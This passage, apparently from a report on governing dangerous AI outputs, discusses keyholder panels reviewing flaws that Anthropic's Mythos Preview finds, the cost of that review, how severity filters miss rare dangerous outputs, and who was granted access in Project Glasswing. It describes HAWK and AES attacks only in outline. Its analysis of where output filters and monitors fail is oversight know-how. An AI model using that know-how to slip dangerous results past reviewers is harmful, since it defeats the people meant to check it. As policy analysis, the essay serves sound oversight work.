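Even the open-source scan's results would be difficult to review. The scan produced about 100 possible flaws a day over the year, so ten-minute reviews by three keyholders would take 50 person-hours daily. Ten minutes is enough to read a summary, but not to reproduce an attack. If each holder needed an eight-hour day per flaw, the work would occupy 300 people.

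Some results take much longer to check than others. Anthropic's program can recover a HAWK-256 key in an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a large server, then use the key to sign a message, which shows that the attack works. The same day it published the HAWK attack, Anthropic also published an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Nobody can run that attack in full, because it needs about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. Mythos Preview took a week to find it, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Participants in the HAWK discussion called for AI-generated attacks to come with working demonstrations or proofs that a computer can check. Either would let keyholders spend less time checking a result and more time deciding whether to publish it.

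People can fall behind a model while checking a single flaw. When Anthropic tested Claude on the Firefox browser, three researchers checked the first flaw before submitting it. By the time they finished, Claude had found 50 more inputs that made the browser crash. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, encouraged the researchers to send everything in bulk without checking each item.

In October 2026, Anthropic turned this kind of arrangement into a service called OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed bug reports to open-source maintainers who sign up for it (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). By signing up, maintainers agree to receive reports on an ongoing basis instead of approving each one, much as a certificate authority approves a key that then signs automatically.

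A quorum of keyholders could approve rules for handling the flaws a model finds. The rules might let software send suspected flaws to a project's registered maintainers, up to 20 a week, but hold anything about a cipher or an industrial control system for the panel to review. The permission could expire after three months. If a model produced 1,000 outputs a day and only one in 1,000 reached the panel, the panel would get one case a day. Three keyholders could each spend four hours on it, for a total of 12 person-hours.

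Adding reviewers also increases the risk of a leak, because each of them has to read the result. If ten people read a result and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 9.6%. Reviewers could use an isolated computer to make copying harder, though a short attack may be easy to memorise.

### Recognising a dangerous output

A panel can review only what reaches it, so someone or something must first recognise an output as dangerous. By late May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 findings in open-source software as high or critical severity. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 91% were real flaws and 62% deserved a high or critical rating.

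The model therefore tended to overrate the severity of flaws, which wastes reviewers' time but is safer than missing dangerous ones. Anthropic gave no comparable results for the 16,817 findings that the model had rated lower. If 2% of those were serious, a panel that relied on the model's ratings would have missed about 336 serious flaws.

The problem grows when dangerous outputs are rare. Suppose a model produces a million outputs a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The filter would send the panel 95 dangerous outputs and about 10,000 harmless ones each day, and would miss the other five dangerous ones. At half an hour per output, the panel's reviews would take about 5,000 person-hours a day.

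The developer could check the filter by having people review a random sample of the outputs it passed. But if they found nothing dangerous among 1,000, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 outputs a day. Random samples are useful for finding common mistakes, but ruling out rare ones would require people to review a very large number of outputs.

Some outputs are dangerous only when combined with others. When van Gent and Pulles published their work on symmetries, they wrote that it did not affect HAWK. A panel would have had little reason to withhold it, yet it provided most of what the later attack needed. A security fix can also look harmless because it is meant to protect people, but Silvanovich's argument implies that attackers can use it to find the flaw it fixes.

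A model can also underestimate how dangerous a result is. Two copies of Mythos Preview worked together on the central idea of the HAWK attack. One rejected it too early as infeasible, but the other continued and found a way to make it work. A filter that relied only on the first copy to judge whether the idea was dangerous might have classified it as a dead end.

For subjects where a mistake would be especially harmful, the developer could have people review every result, however serious it looks. That would be practical for a small internal project on ciphers, whose outputs stay on the developer's machines until someone approves them. A public service that has to answer within seconds can't wait for review, so its developer has to rely more on blocking certain requests and deciding who can use the model.

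### Who chose the recipients

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic made the most important decision before the model found anything, when it chose who could use the model. Partners' engineers could then read the flaws the model found without asking a panel. In June, the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company looked for organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

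One objection is that a private company decided who got an early chance to protect themselves. Some founding partners are large technology companies whose competitors had to wait. A small hospital might be just as vulnerable as a national power company, but its software would not meet a test based on 100 million people. Anthropic consulted the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government before the expansion, but it has not described a way for rejected organisations to appeal.

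Anthropic replies that no developer had safeguards strong enough for a public release, so someone had to go first. A fix in widely shared software also protects people outside the programme. Anthropic wrote at the launch that "No single organization can do this alone" and described roles for governments and other companies. This is a good argument for a limited release, but a weaker one for letting Anthropic choose the recipients.

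Anthropic also could not control what other developers did. While Mythos Preview was still restricted, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which seemed only slightly worse at carrying out a cyberattack, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. This weakened Anthropic's position as gatekeeper and gave its partners less time to prepare. The US government briefly took over part of the decision in June, choosing which organisations could use the newer Mythos 5.

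A mixed panel could have approved the selection instead. If three people had each spent an hour on each of the 150 new organisations, that would have taken 450 person-hours, which is less work than a single day's review of 1,000 outputs. Outside members could also have heard appeals from organisations that Anthropic left out.

Individual approval becomes impractical as access widens. *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic expanded a separate programme that gives vetted security professionals its strongest models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need such tools. Three one-hour reviews for each of 200,000 applicants would take 600,000 person-hours, so a panel would have to approve the admission rules and hear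 only disputed cases.
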